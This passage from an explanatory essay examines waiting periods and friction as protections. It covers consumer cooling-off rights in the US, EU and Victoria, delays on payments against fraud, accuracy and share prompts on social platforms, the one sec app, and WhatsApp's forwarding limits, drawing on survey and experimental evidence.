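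Maine adopted a 72-hour wait in 2024, after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston. A federal judge blocked it in February 2025, but the First Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, let the state enforce it again while the case continued. According to campaign groups following the litigation, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Maine case in October 2026, and the New Mexico case was still active in November. That refusal sets no precedent, so states outside the Tenth Circuit still have no national ruling on whether they can make gun buyers wait.

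## Cooling-off periods in consumer law and finance

Someone who regrets ordering a new roof has usually already signed a binding contract and needs a right to cancel it, whereas a gun buyer who loses interest during a waiting period can just stay away. England introduced a right to cancel in 1964 for goods bought on instalments, and Michigan passed its own law in 1965. A nationwide rule for door-to-door sales from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took effect in 1974.

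Legislators were worried about high-pressure selling in people's homes. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) quotes a sales script for a camera that starts with a price of $9.97 a year. The salesman then asks whether the customer could pay $9.97 a month instead, for 15 months, to save the company 14 years of bookkeeping. Many people found it hard to ask a salesman to leave, and they had no other prices to compare. A cooling-off period would give them a few days to reconsider without the salesman present.

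In 1968 Congress nearly required a waiting period for loans secured by a borrower's home. The House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before taking the home as security. When negotiators from the House and Senate merged their bills, they replaced this with a right to cancel within three business days after the deal. Their report gives no reason for the change.

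### The American and European rules

The FTC's *16 CFR Part 429* covers consumer goods and services sold in person away from the seller's usual place of business, such as in the buyer's home, a hotel room or a fairground. The price must be at least $25 in the home or $130 elsewhere. The rule does not cover land, insurance, securities or anything sold entirely online, by post or by phone. A buyer who needs something in an emergency can waive the right to cancel, but only in a handwritten statement that describes the emergency.

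When the buyer signs, the seller must provide a dated contract or receipt and two copies of a cancellation form, and must explain the right to cancel aloud. The buyer has until midnight of the third business day after signing to mail or deliver a signed cancellation notice, and need not give a reason. The FTC counts Saturdays as business days but not Sundays or federal holidays, so someone who signs on a Friday normally has until Tuesday night.

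After a cancellation, the seller has ten business days to return the money and anything the buyer traded in. The buyer must make any delivered goods available for collection, but may keep them if the seller does not collect them within 20 days. The seller must also wait until the fifth business day has passed before selling the buyer's debt to a finance company, which might otherwise demand payment for a cancelled sale.

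The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) is broader, giving buyers 14 days to cancel online, telephone and postal purchases as well as those made on the doorstep. The period starts when the contract is made for services, but on delivery for goods, so the buyer can examine the product before deciding. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about this right, the buyer gets up to 12 extra months.

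European buyers can cancel with a standard form or any other clear statement. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days, but may withhold the refund until the goods come back or the buyer proves they have been sent. Buyers usually pay the return postage. They also owe compensation if they used the goods more than examining them required. If a service started early at their request, they pay for the part they received.

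Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, often called the withdrawal button, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. Under the legal text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* (2022), the function must carry a label such as "withdraw from contract here" and stay available throughout the withdrawal period. Buyers identify themselves and the contract, then press a second button to confirm, and the trader sends a receipt. ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) notes that telephone and doorstep sales are exempt.

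The button removes most of the effort of cancelling, but it does not help buyers who have forgotten their right to cancel or do not want to think about the purchase again. For financial services sold at a distance, the same law also requires the seller to remind customers of this right between one and seven days after the contract if they received the required information less than a day before they were bound.

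### How often buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought were subject to cooling-off rules. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, mostly home-improvement contractors and a few gyms, and 155 of them said they gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel. Of these, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

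Earlier American surveys had similar results, but Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) found more use of cancellation rights. It estimated from 1,500 telephone interviews that about 8% of consumers in the Australian state had used one in the previous two years.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 1969 (one-day right) | about 44 dealers | seven dealers knew of any cancellation under the law |
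| United States, 1981 | over 1,400 consumers | none |
| United States, 1981 | 100 executives | 0.3% of contracts |
| Victoria, 2009 | 1,500 consumers | about 8% of consumers in two years |
| United States, 2010 | sellers giving written notice | 64% said never or under 1% |

(The American figures are from Sovern.)

Victoria's 8% is a share of people, not of contracts, so someone who signed four contracts and cancelled one is included. Victorians also had ten days to cancel doorstep and telephone sales, and the state's cooling-off rights covered used cars and houses. The figures are therefore closer than they look, though Victorians probably did cancel more often.

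The 1981 consumer survey suggests one reason why Americans cancelled so rarely. Nearly 82% of buyers did not receive the product until the three days were over, because sellers often delay delivery until the buyer can no longer cancel. These buyers could regret the price or the decision in time, but they could not yet know whether the product was any good. The European cooling-off period avoids this problem by starting on delivery.

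### Telling buyers aloud

Sovern also compared 51 sellers who relied on the written notice of the right to cancel alone with 106 who told buyers in person as well. Of those who relied on the notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, and 20% reported a cancellation rate of 1% or more. Among those who told buyers in person, the figures were 27% and 43%. One seller admitted avoiding the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

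The gap is statistically significant, but sellers chose whether to go through the contract aloud, and the comparison does not account for business size. If 1% of all buyers cancel, a contractor who has signed 50 contracts has a 61% chance of never having seen a cancellation, while one who has signed 1,000 has almost no chance. If larger firms are more likely to go through the contract aloud, some of the gap would appear even if talking made no difference.

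Still, it is plausible that spoken notice leads more buyers to cancel. Many people do not read contracts, and hearing the seller mention cancellation may make it feel more acceptable. The FTC rule already requires sellers to tell buyers aloud about their right to cancel, but many home contractors are instead covered by the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires only written notice. Sovern recommends adding spoken notice to the laws that lack it, but doubts this would be enough. Even among sellers who told their customers, only 14% had a cancellation rate of 5% or more.

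### Do sellers behave better because the right exists?

Few cancellations could also be a sign that a cooling-off period is working. A salesman has less reason to bully customers if he knows they can cancel a few days later. Sellers would then drop their worst methods, and buyers would have less to regret and cancel less often, which would make the right look useless. A similar point about counting cancellations applies in Michel and Stenzel's model, where the seller changes the price in response to a cooling-off policy.

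Officials gave the FTC some support for this reading in the early 1970s. The president of the Maryland Consumers Association said the group had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect. The evidence from Michigan was less encouraging. The state's consumer council had received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales, but only seven of those buyers had tried to cancel in time.

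Sovern finds it implausible that the threat of cancellation deters dishonest sellers, because customers almost never cancel. Rare cancellations don't rule out deterrence, since the threat can still work if sellers expect customers to cancel when treated badly. But many customers in the Michigan cases were treated badly and still did not cancel. It is also doubtful that the FTC rule changed much behaviour. In 1981, 43 of the 53 executives who knew their firm's practice before 1974 said the firm had already let customers cancel, and most of those firms had allowed more than three days.

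A proper test would compare similar places with and without the right. The 1981 consumer survey tried this for telephone sales, which only some states covered, and found that 76.6% of buyers were very satisfied in states with a right to cancel and 69.6% in states without one. But the samples were small, and people in states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it. In an interview with Marketplace, *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, Sovern says that sellers may be offering better deals or that the right may be doing no good.

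### What the right costs

Before these laws passed, sellers predicted disaster. A lawyer for Amway, which sells household goods through individual distributors, told a Senate committee that a right to cancel would lead to the "total destruction of our industry". In Sovern's survey, 65% of the sellers who answered the question said the right had cost them nothing, and another 18% said it had cost them very little. When the FTC invited comments on its rule in 2009, only one merchant, a seafood company, objected. It pointed out that fresh fish would be useless if collected several weeks after a cancelled sale, so the customer would get it free.

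Cooling-off rights cost sellers little partly because few people use them. If spoken notices or withdrawal buttons lead more people to cancel, sellers' costs will rise, and they may raise their prices.

Consumer Affairs Victoria divides the costs of cooling-off periods into delay, administration and moral hazard, where buyers may take less care, or use a product and then return it, because somebody else bears the loss. Victoria limits moral hazard by letting some sellers keep a small part of the price when a buyer backs out. The seller may keep 100 Australian dollars or a percentage of the price, whichever is greater. The percentage is 1% for a used car and 0.2% for a house, so backing out of a 500,000-dollar house purchase costs the buyer 1,000 dollars. These charges discourage careless signing, but they also give people who signed under pressure another reason to go through with the purchase.

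Cooling-off periods were nonetheless popular in Victoria, where 91% of consumers called them an important safety net. People may value a right they never expect to use, much as they value insurance. But a right that feels protective can also do harm. Legislators may wrongly think they have solved a problem, and sellers can use the right as a defence. Sovern describes how First Alliance, a predatory lender, defended itself in the press by saying a borrower had had two opportunities to cancel.

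Traders in Victoria saw little purpose in a cooling-off right for building contracts and retirement village places, where buyers rarely or never used it. The long negotiations before signing already served as a waiting period, and people who had doubts about such a large commitment generally dropped out during them.

### Why reversing a decision is hard

People tend to value something more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, whichever it was. Another study found that merely holding a coupon for a restaurant made people like that restaurant more. A buyer may therefore become attached to a product days before it arrives.

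*The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2012) argues that doorstep selling adds to this attachment. An unexpected visit catches people off guard, so they respond quickly and without much thought. The seller may then ask for something large, accept a refusal and offer something smaller. The smaller offer feels like a concession, and the customer feels obliged to make one in return. Once they have agreed, a wish to be consistent keeps them from withdrawing.

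Acting on a decision seems to strengthen this wish. In one experiment, doing a small favour made people more willing to do a larger one later, while just agreeing to do it had no significant effect. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found that some sales organisations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves. A customer who has written out the order is less likely to cancel it.

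Cancelling also takes effort, and Hoeppner argues that this effort and the buyer's psychology reinforce each other. A buyer who feels awkward about backing out will readily use the trouble of posting a form as an excuse to do nothing. Sellers therefore have an incentive to secure agreement firm enough to outlast the cancellation period. Hoeppner predicts that too many people will sign and too few will cancel, but derives this from earlier research and does not measure it.

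The first half of that prediction implies that the right to cancel encourages people to buy. They may sign while still unsure because they expect to cancel if they change their minds, and then never get around to cancelling. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought the right made buyers more willing to buy, and 58% thought it did not. These figures reflect only the impressions of sellers who had little reason to have studied the question.

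Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University in Australia surveyed 759 consumers online to see whether they resisted changing their minds under either cooling-off or opt-in arrangements. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when the alternative was subjectively better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

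This suggests that many people will reconsider if someone makes them decide again, but not if they have to reopen the matter themselves. It is less clear whether the 30% figure would hold for real sales, because an online survey doesn't put a salesman in the buyer's home, and Harrison does not explain in the summary what counted as a response. In an earlier study of families who had bought poor educational software at home, Harrison found that buyers were very unlikely to cancel once they had signed.

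### Waits before the money moves

A wait before the commitment avoids much of this, because there is no purchase to defend or send back, but it can still be very unpopular. The US Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 (RESPA) made homebuyers wait at least 12 days after receiving certain disclosures before completing a purchase. Some closings took far longer, possibly because lenders made the delays worse to try to undermine the law. Buyers impatient to move in surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law, and by 2013 the rules required only that borrowers could see the final disclosures one business day before closing.

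The United Kingdom makes first-time investors in cryptocurrency wait 24 hours before they can invest. These investors may have decided within minutes, whereas house buyers who have already spent months on a purchase gain little from another 12 days. A right to cancel would work badly for cryptocurrency because its price keeps changing. If investors could return a coin for a full refund within 14 days, they would keep it when the price rose and cancel when it fell, leaving the seller with every loss. The European rules on financial services give no right to cancel purchases of foreign exchange, shares and similar products whose price may change during the cancellation period. A wait before the purchase avoids this problem, though a sudden rise in price during the 24 hours could make a beginner more eager to buy.

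Waits also help against fraud, for which a right to cancel is almost useless because the refund has to come from the seller, and a fraudster will not pay it. A witness at the FTC's hearings in 1971 described buying magazines from a young man who promised that the contract could be cancelled at any time. The company ignored the witness's attempts to cancel, and the office address on the contract was false.

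In the UK and Singapore, banks can delay suspicious payments. Suppose a caller claims to work for a bank's security team and tells a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account within ten minutes, before thieves empty the old one. The deadline keeps the customer frightened and leaves no time to check the story. If the bank holds the payment until the next day, the fear may fade, and the customer can ring the bank's real number or mention the call to a relative. The bank can also make its own enquiries, so unlike a wait that relies only on a change of mind, the delay can work even if the customer still believes the caller.

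Delays should work much better against a fraud that relies on a sudden emergency than against one built up over months. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a fake emergency has a 5% chance of being exposed in each hour. The chance that the customer is still deceived after 24 hours is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, so the delay saves roughly seven victims in ten. If the fraudster has instead spent months posing as a romantic partner and has taught the victim to distrust the bank, the hourly chance of exposure might be only 0.5%. In that case, about 89% of victims will still pay after the wait.

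Android's 2026 waiting period for installing apps from unverified developers makes the same kind of fraud harder, because a caller who talks someone into installing a harmful app can no longer complete the fraud in one conversation. But the wait also affects people who knowingly use software from a small developer, and they gain nothing from it. Banks can limit this kind of burden by delaying only suspicious payments, as long as they can tell which ones are suspicious. Delaying one honest payment for every fraudulent one is much easier to justify than delaying a thousand honest payments for each fraudulent one.

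The surveys of sellers and consumers in America and Victoria did not cover any of these waits. Low use of cancellation rights is not evidence against them either, because a wait begins without the customer having to do anything. A bank could better measure the benefit of a wait by comparing its total fraud losses with those of similar banks without one. Counting the payments it has stopped is not enough, because some customers will pay after the delay and some fraudsters will move to a bank or payment method with no delay.

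### What happens when the buyer does nothing

Harrison and Hoeppner both want a sale to lapse unless the buyer confirms it, whereas under a right to cancel it stands unless the buyer withdraws. Harrison proposes that the buyer should have to confirm a contract signed at home by contacting the company between 24 and 48 hours later, and thinks this would work best if the seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime. The Deakin survey does not test that version directly, since its 30% responded when the seller contacted them. Hoeppner compares the idea to German law on minors, whose contracts generally need a guardian's consent, with the buyer's future self acting as the guardian in a doorstep sale.

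The proposal predates both papers. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, drafted a model law under which people who bought something away from the seller's premises owed nothing until they confirmed the purchase in writing. The European directive already lets member states adopt a similar rule for telephone sales, so that customers are bound only once they have signed the offer or sent written consent.

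Under an opt-in rule, people who want the product may lose it because they forget to confirm. Suppose 100 people sign a contract and ten of them would no longer want it after a day's thought. If three of the ten use a right to cancel, seven remain bound by a contract they don't want. Under an opt-in rule, all ten can get out of the contract by doing nothing, but if only 80% of the other 90 confirm, 18 people lose a purchase they wanted.

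The size of each loss determines which rule does less damage. If an unwanted contract costs a buyer 500, the right to cancel leaves total losses of 3,500. The opt-in rule leaves losses of only 900 if a lapsed contract costs the buyer 50 for the trouble of ordering again. But if a lapse costs 200, perhaps because a special price has expired, the total is 3,600, slightly more than under the right to cancel. Opting in therefore suits expensive commitments that people can easily make again the next day. It is a poor fit for urgent repairs and hardly worth the trouble for cheap purchases.

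The default also changes what sellers want to make easy. Sellers who lose money on cancellations have a reason to hide the cancellation form, which is why European law now specifies the wording on the button. Requiring buyers to confirm the purchase instead gives sellers a reason to make confirming simple. That protects satisfied buyers from losing a deal because they forgot to confirm, but if confirming takes one tap on a text message, many people may tap without reconsidering the purchase.

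## Prompts that interrupt posting, sharing and app use

Responding to a share prompt takes about as little effort as confirming a purchase by text message. On Twitter (now X), people who tried to retweet a news article they hadn't opened saw a reminder that a headline doesn't tell the whole story. They could open the article, retweet it anyway or decide not to share it. People who had read the article in print or in another app also saw the reminder, because Twitter could only track clicks on its own service.

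Prompts have different triggers. Twitter's article prompt appeared when a user tried to retweet an article without having opened it. Instagram's "Are you sure you want to post this?" appears when software classes a comment as bullying, so it depends on the software classifying comments correctly. An advertisement in the feed that reminds people to think about accuracy needs no trigger.

Prompts also differ in how much they require of people. A pause, like Instagram's, gives people a moment to reconsider. An accuracy reminder gets them to think about truth, often by having them rate one headline unrelated to what they are about to share. The most demanding prompts ask people to read an article or explain their reasoning before they post. If the platform locked the share button until they had done so, the prompt would become an engagement gate.

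Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, list prompts among the measures that curb false posts by adding context instead of removing anything. Accuracy reminders are especially convenient for platforms because the company doesn't have to decide what is true, as Pennycook and Rand (2022) point out in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*.

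### Explaining a headline before sharing it

In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help*, Fazio (2020) showed 24 political headlines, half of them false, to 501 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each headline, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). About half of them had to explain how they knew the headline was true or false before rating it.

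People who only gave ratings were almost as willing to share false headlines (2.11 on average) as true ones (2.17). Explaining lowered the average for false headlines to 1.79, while the average for true ones barely changed, at 2.20. The proportion who were at least "likely" to share one or more false headlines fell from 57% to 39%.

The effect was about half as large for false headlines that people had seen earlier in the experiment, a drop of 0.22 points compared with 0.42 for new ones. Fazio suggests that repetition had made these headlines seem truer. If that is right, a prompt will do less to slow a rumour that has been circulating for days.

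It isn't clear which part of the task made the difference. Writing an explanation takes time, makes people consult what they know and suggests to them that accuracy matters. The experiment did not test these effects separately.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, tested prompts on 1,668 people, adding them one at a time. Asking whether a headline was accurate reduced the sharing of false headlines by 37% and of true ones by 18%. Also asking for a written reason reduced the remaining sharing by 27% and 14%. Together, the two prompts eliminated about 54% of false shares and 29% of true ones. Adding a checklist of possible reasons reduced both kinds of sharing by nearly the same proportion (17% and 18%), so people shared less but were no more selective.

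These percentages can be misleading because people were less willing to share false headlines from the start. The same absolute drop is therefore a larger percentage for false headlines than for true ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether the prompts had a larger absolute effect on false headlines, and the results were not significant.

They argue that the ratio of true to false posts shared matters more than the difference between the two sharing rates. Suppose a user shares 20% of the true posts they see and 10% of the false ones, and a prompt cuts both figures by five points. The difference is still ten points, but if the user sees equal numbers of each, they now share three true posts for every false one instead of two. Pennycook and Rand prefer to measure the difference, because a prompt that reduces true and false sharing equally may just be making people reluctant to share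 anything. The difference is the better test of whether people are thinking about accuracy, while the ratio describes what their followers will see. But in this example the prompt also reduces the sharing of true posts by a quarter, which a platform may not accept.

Some people also share stories they know to be false, and they learn nothing new from a question about accuracy. In the experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, participants still shared about 6% of the headlines they had just judged inaccurate. Their most common explanation was that the story was funny, or that it would be amusing to see which friends believed it. Others wanted to start a debate or warn people that the story was wrong.

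A prompt would probably have a smaller effect on a real platform than in the experiment, where participants judged every headline before deciding whether to share it. On a platform, a share prompt reaches people who have already decided to share, and they may be harder to dissuade.

### The dispute over accuracy reminders

Reminding people about accuracy once would add much less friction than prompting them before every share, if the effect carried over to everything they shared afterwards. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook et al., 2020) tested this with about 850 Americans. Some of them first rated the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to the pandemic, and then everyone said how likely they would be to share 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. The reminder nearly tripled sharing discernment, meaning how much more willing people are to share true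 headlines than false ones, but people who had not seen it hardly distinguished between the two.

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with some newer headlines that the original team supplied or approved. They found no effect among the first 701 people, so they ran a second round, as planned. The combined sample of 1,583 showed a small effect (p = 0.017), but that p-value is somewhat too low because they did not adjust it for testing the data twice.

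Roozenbeek and colleagues put the effect at about half the original size, because discernment was 2.8 times higher with the reminder than without it in the original study and 1.4 times higher in the replication. The regression estimates fell further, to less than 40% of the original (from 0.039 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1).

They also noticed that the original team had predicted people would share fewer false headlines, but the improvement it reported came from people being more willing to share true ones. In the replication, people were less willing to share false headlines, and their willingness to share true ones did not change significantly. There was also some sign that the effect was concentrated in the first few headlines. In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *A ‘Nudge’ May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek called the effect "small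 and fleeting".

Pennycook and Rand responded with an analysis of all 20 experiments their group had run on accuracy reminders between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven had never been published, so the average does not depend on a selection of successful experiments. The reminders reduced the intention to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on true ones. Discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines, rose by 72%, a large percentage because the gap was small to begin with. If people saw equal numbers of true and false headlines and acted on their stated intentions, the reminders would reduce false headlines from 46% to 43% of what they share.

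The two sides' results are closer than their dispute suggests. In the replication, willingness to share false headlines fell by about 7%, counting the lowest answer on the scale as zero. Pennycook and Rand report an average drop of 8% for reminders that use a single headline, and about twice that when they combined several reminders. They also found that the effect did not fade significantly from one headline to the next. But these experiments take minutes, so neither side can tell from its data whether the effect lasts until the following day.

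| Prompt | Study | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain before rating | Fazio | −29% | no significant change |
| Judge accuracy of each headline | Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | −37% | −18% |
| Judge accuracy and write a reason | Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | −54% | −29% |
| One or more reminders at the start | Pennycook and Rand | −10% | no significant change |
| One reminder at the start | Roozenbeek and colleagues | −7% | no significant change |

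(Changes in stated willingness to share, counting the lowest answer as zero. Some are calculated from the published averages.)

Prompts attached to each headline had much larger effects than reminders at the start. They also require far more work, and nobody knows how many people would put up with writing a reason for every post.

Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, which led to a separate argument about whether reminders work on conservatives. Researchers from both sides settled most of it in a joint 2024 paper, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which pools 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analyses them in 70 ways. Reminders improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in every analysis, but the effect of reminders that use a single headline differed significantly by party.

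Results also vary between countries. The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a study of 16 countries in which accuracy reminders helped in some countries but not in those where more people believed false claims. This makes sense, since thinking about accuracy won't stop people from sharing a false story they believe.

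### What Twitter measured

Twitter tested all its prompts on real users but published only selected results. In September 2020 it announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the article prompt, and that the number of people opening articles before retweeting them had risen by 33%. Some people decided not to retweet after opening the article, but Twitter did not say how many. It also did not report separate figures for accurate and misleading articles. The prompt clearly led people to open more articles, but the figures don't show whether people read them or whether what they shared improved.

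A month later, before the American presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button. Pressing it now opened a box for a comment, and adding one made the post a "quote tweet". Users could still leave the box empty and retweet as before with one extra tap, although *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) describes the change as requiring a comment.

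Twitter had hoped people would add their own thoughts, and dropped the change in December because few did. Quote tweets rose, but 45% of the additional ones were a single word of agreement and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. The extra tap reduced total sharing, counting both retweets and quote tweets, by 20%, a large effect for so little friction. But Twitter published no evidence that the posts people stopped sharing were worse than the rest, and people probably dropped the ones they cared least about, whether true or false.

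There is better evidence for the prompt about offensive replies. When software detected insulting language in a reply, Twitter asked the user to review it before sending. The user could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. In early tests the software often mistook sarcasm and banter between friends for abuse. By May 2021 Twitter was reporting that 34% of people who saw the prompt revised their reply or did not send it, and that people wrote 11% fewer offensive replies afterwards.

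Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico published a randomised trial of the prompt in 2022. Users who could be shown it posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and the tweets that had triggered a prompt drew fewer offensive replies.

The 34% figure is much higher than the 6% because it counts every edit, including edits that left the reply just as offensive, and includes people who might have reconsidered without a prompt. Only the comparison with a control group, which found the 6% reduction, shows how much less abuse there was. That reduction is modest, but the prompt achieved it without removing anyone's post.

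### Reminders on real platforms

Researchers have also tested accuracy reminders in field trials. In one, Pennycook and colleagues privately messaged Twitter users who had been sharing low-quality news and asked them to rate a single headline. The quality of the news sources those users shared afterwards rose by 4.8%, according to 1Cademy's notes on *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021).

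The biggest trials used advertisements. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports one experiment with 33 million Facebook users and another with about 76,000 Twitter users. On Facebook, the ad made people who had shared misinformation in the previous week 2.6% less likely to share any in the hour after seeing it. Of every 1,000 people who would otherwise have shared some in that hour, 974 still did. The Twitter users received three ads a day for more than a week. The newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion summarises the trials as showing that reminders could reduce the resharing of misinformation by about 6%.

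These effects are smaller than the 10% in Pennycook and Rand's surveys, as one would expect, since people can scroll past an ad but not a survey question, and stated intentions are only a rough guide to behaviour. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* found a 4.9% reduction in an experiment on Facebook Messenger, with a plausible range of under 1% to about 9%. Warning flags and links to related articles, which platforms already used, had no effect in the same experiment.

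Reminders at least seem well targeted. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders to differentiate news* tested them in a more realistic setting, where news appeared alongside ordinary social posts. People shared higher-quality news, and the reminder did not affect how often they shared social posts or clicked "like".

The Facebook result covers only an hour, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. The measurement period can also change the result. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* (2025) describes two studies that showed a total of 967,640 Twitter users either an educational video about emotional manipulation or a control video. The educational video made no meaningful difference to what people shared. But the researchers could produce significant effects, sometimes in opposite directions, by changing the statistical method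 or by measuring over one hour instead of six or 24. They attribute this to noise from the way Twitter matches ads to users. These studies do not refute the Facebook trial, which tested a different message on a far larger sample, but its small one-hour effect needs confirmation over longer periods.

None of these trials showed the reminder when people were about to share something. A prompt at that moment would be harder to miss and might well have a larger effect, at least until people got used to tapping through it.

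### Combining friction with a test

Jahn and colleagues used a computer simulation to study whether friction improves what circulates on a social network. At each step, some simulated users act, and each is equally likely to post something new or share a post from their feed. With probability f, a prompt stops a user from sharing a post, because they either reconsider or fail a short test.

Users who get through are normally more likely to choose more engaging posts. They pick post i with probability eᵢ/Σe, where e is how engaging a post is and the sum covers every post in the feed. Users who have seen a prompt before may have learned from it, so with probability ℓ they choose by quality q instead, and the chance of picking post i becomes qᵢ/Σq.

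When nobody learns (ℓ = 0), more friction reduces the number of posts without changing their average quality. This follows from the model's assumptions that the prompt stops good and bad posts alike and that a post's quality is unrelated to how engaging it is. Twitter's quote-tweet experiment, which reduced sharing by 20%, may have been close to this case. Real prompts can raise average quality if people are more willing to abandon doubtful posts than sound ones, as Fazio's participants were after explaining their reasoning.

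Adding learning changes the result considerably. At f = 0.1, the prompt stops only one action in twenty, but average quality still rises by more than a third, to about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, if users always apply what they learned. If they apply it half the time, quality reaches about 0.41. More friction brings no further improvement, because it also stops users who have learned to recognise quality from sharing.

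The model therefore supports rare prompts that teach something over frequent ones that merely obstruct. But it assumes that people learn from the prompts, and a simulation can't show how much they really would. Jahn and colleagues propose a field experiment in which randomly chosen users answer multiple-choice questions about the platform's rules before they share or like a post. They mention a Norwegian public broadcaster that successfully quizzed readers on an article before letting them comment. That quiz covered what readers were about to discuss, whereas a user could know all the platform's rules and still be unable to tell whether a story is true.

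### Delaying an app and offering a way out

The app "one sec" adds friction to opening other apps. Users choose the apps they want to open less often, most commonly Instagram. When they tap one of these, an animation, six seconds long by default, guides them through a breath. The screen then shows how much they have used that app, with buttons to continue or turn back.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open an app. They also made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. Together, the two effects reduced actual openings by 57%.

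This part of the research had no control group. People tend to install such an app when they are unhappy with their phone use, and some would have cut down anyway. Riedel also develops the app, so independent confirmation would be useful.

The more informative part is an online experiment in which 500 people chose whether to watch real viral video clips. It tested the app's three features separately: a message encouraging people to think, a delay, and an explicit offer to turn back. The offer reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message had no effect.

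A plausible explanation is that a delay by itself leaves people waiting for something they have already chosen, while an offer to turn back makes them choose again, much as a seller's request to confirm did in Harrison's survey on cooling-off periods. The offer also makes stopping as easy as going on. This suggests that a designer who can use only one of the two should choose the offer to turn back over the delay.

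The message failed, but words can sometimes help. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people had to state what they wanted to do on Facebook before it opened, and later received reminders of their answer. They spent less time on Facebook, perhaps because a question that needs an answer is harder to ignore than advice.

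Haliburton and colleagues also analysed 1.3 million interruptions among 1,039 people who had used one sec for an average of 13 weeks. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Overall, people turned back 33% of the time, but this share fell over time. Some users said they now opened Instagram only when they had a reason to, so there was no point in turning back. Another said the wait had become routine and no longer stopped them. The data fit either explanation for the decline, and both could be true of different people.

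The sample probably makes the app look better than it is, because the researchers recruited through a banner inside one sec and missed everyone who had already deleted it. Even among those who kept it, 27% stopped using it for at least two days at some point. Attempts to open the chosen apps rose just before these breaks, which suggests people were most likely to stop using one sec when they were most tempted.

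All of these people had also asked to be interrupted. They picked the apps, set the length of the delay and could switch it off whenever they liked. Twitter's users chose none of this, and many were happy with the post they were about to share. People who want help keeping a resolution have a reason to turn back, so the 36% of attempts that ended that way in the one sec study are a poor guide to how often people would stop at a prompt imposed on them.

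## Limits on how far a message can be forwarded

WhatsApp's forwarding limit applies to all users, including those who have no wish to stop, whereas people installed one sec because they wanted help stopping. The limit slows forwarding without showing users a question or reminder. Someone can still send a message to thirty groups, but only a few groups at a time.

WhatsApp originally let people forward a message to 256 chats at once, each of which could be a group of up to 256 people. In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers circulated on the app in India and led to more than two dozen deaths, according to *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2026). That July, WhatsApp announced a test of lower limits in *More changes to forwarding* (2018). The worldwide limit was 20 chats, Fortune (2018) reported. In India, where people forward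 more than anywhere else, the limit was five, and the company also removed the quick-forward button next to photos and videos. Six months later, WhatsApp cut the limit to five everywhere.

WhatsApp introduced its strictest rule in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Users can forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already been forwarded many times. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to the app, "many" means five. The count is sent with the message, so the app can apply the rule without anyone at the company reading the text.

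| From | Chats at once | Largest group | Most people one action could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| before July 2018 | 256 | 256 | 65,536 |
| July 2018 | 20 (India: five) | 256 | 5,120 (India: 1,280) |
| January 2019 | five | 256 | 1,280 |
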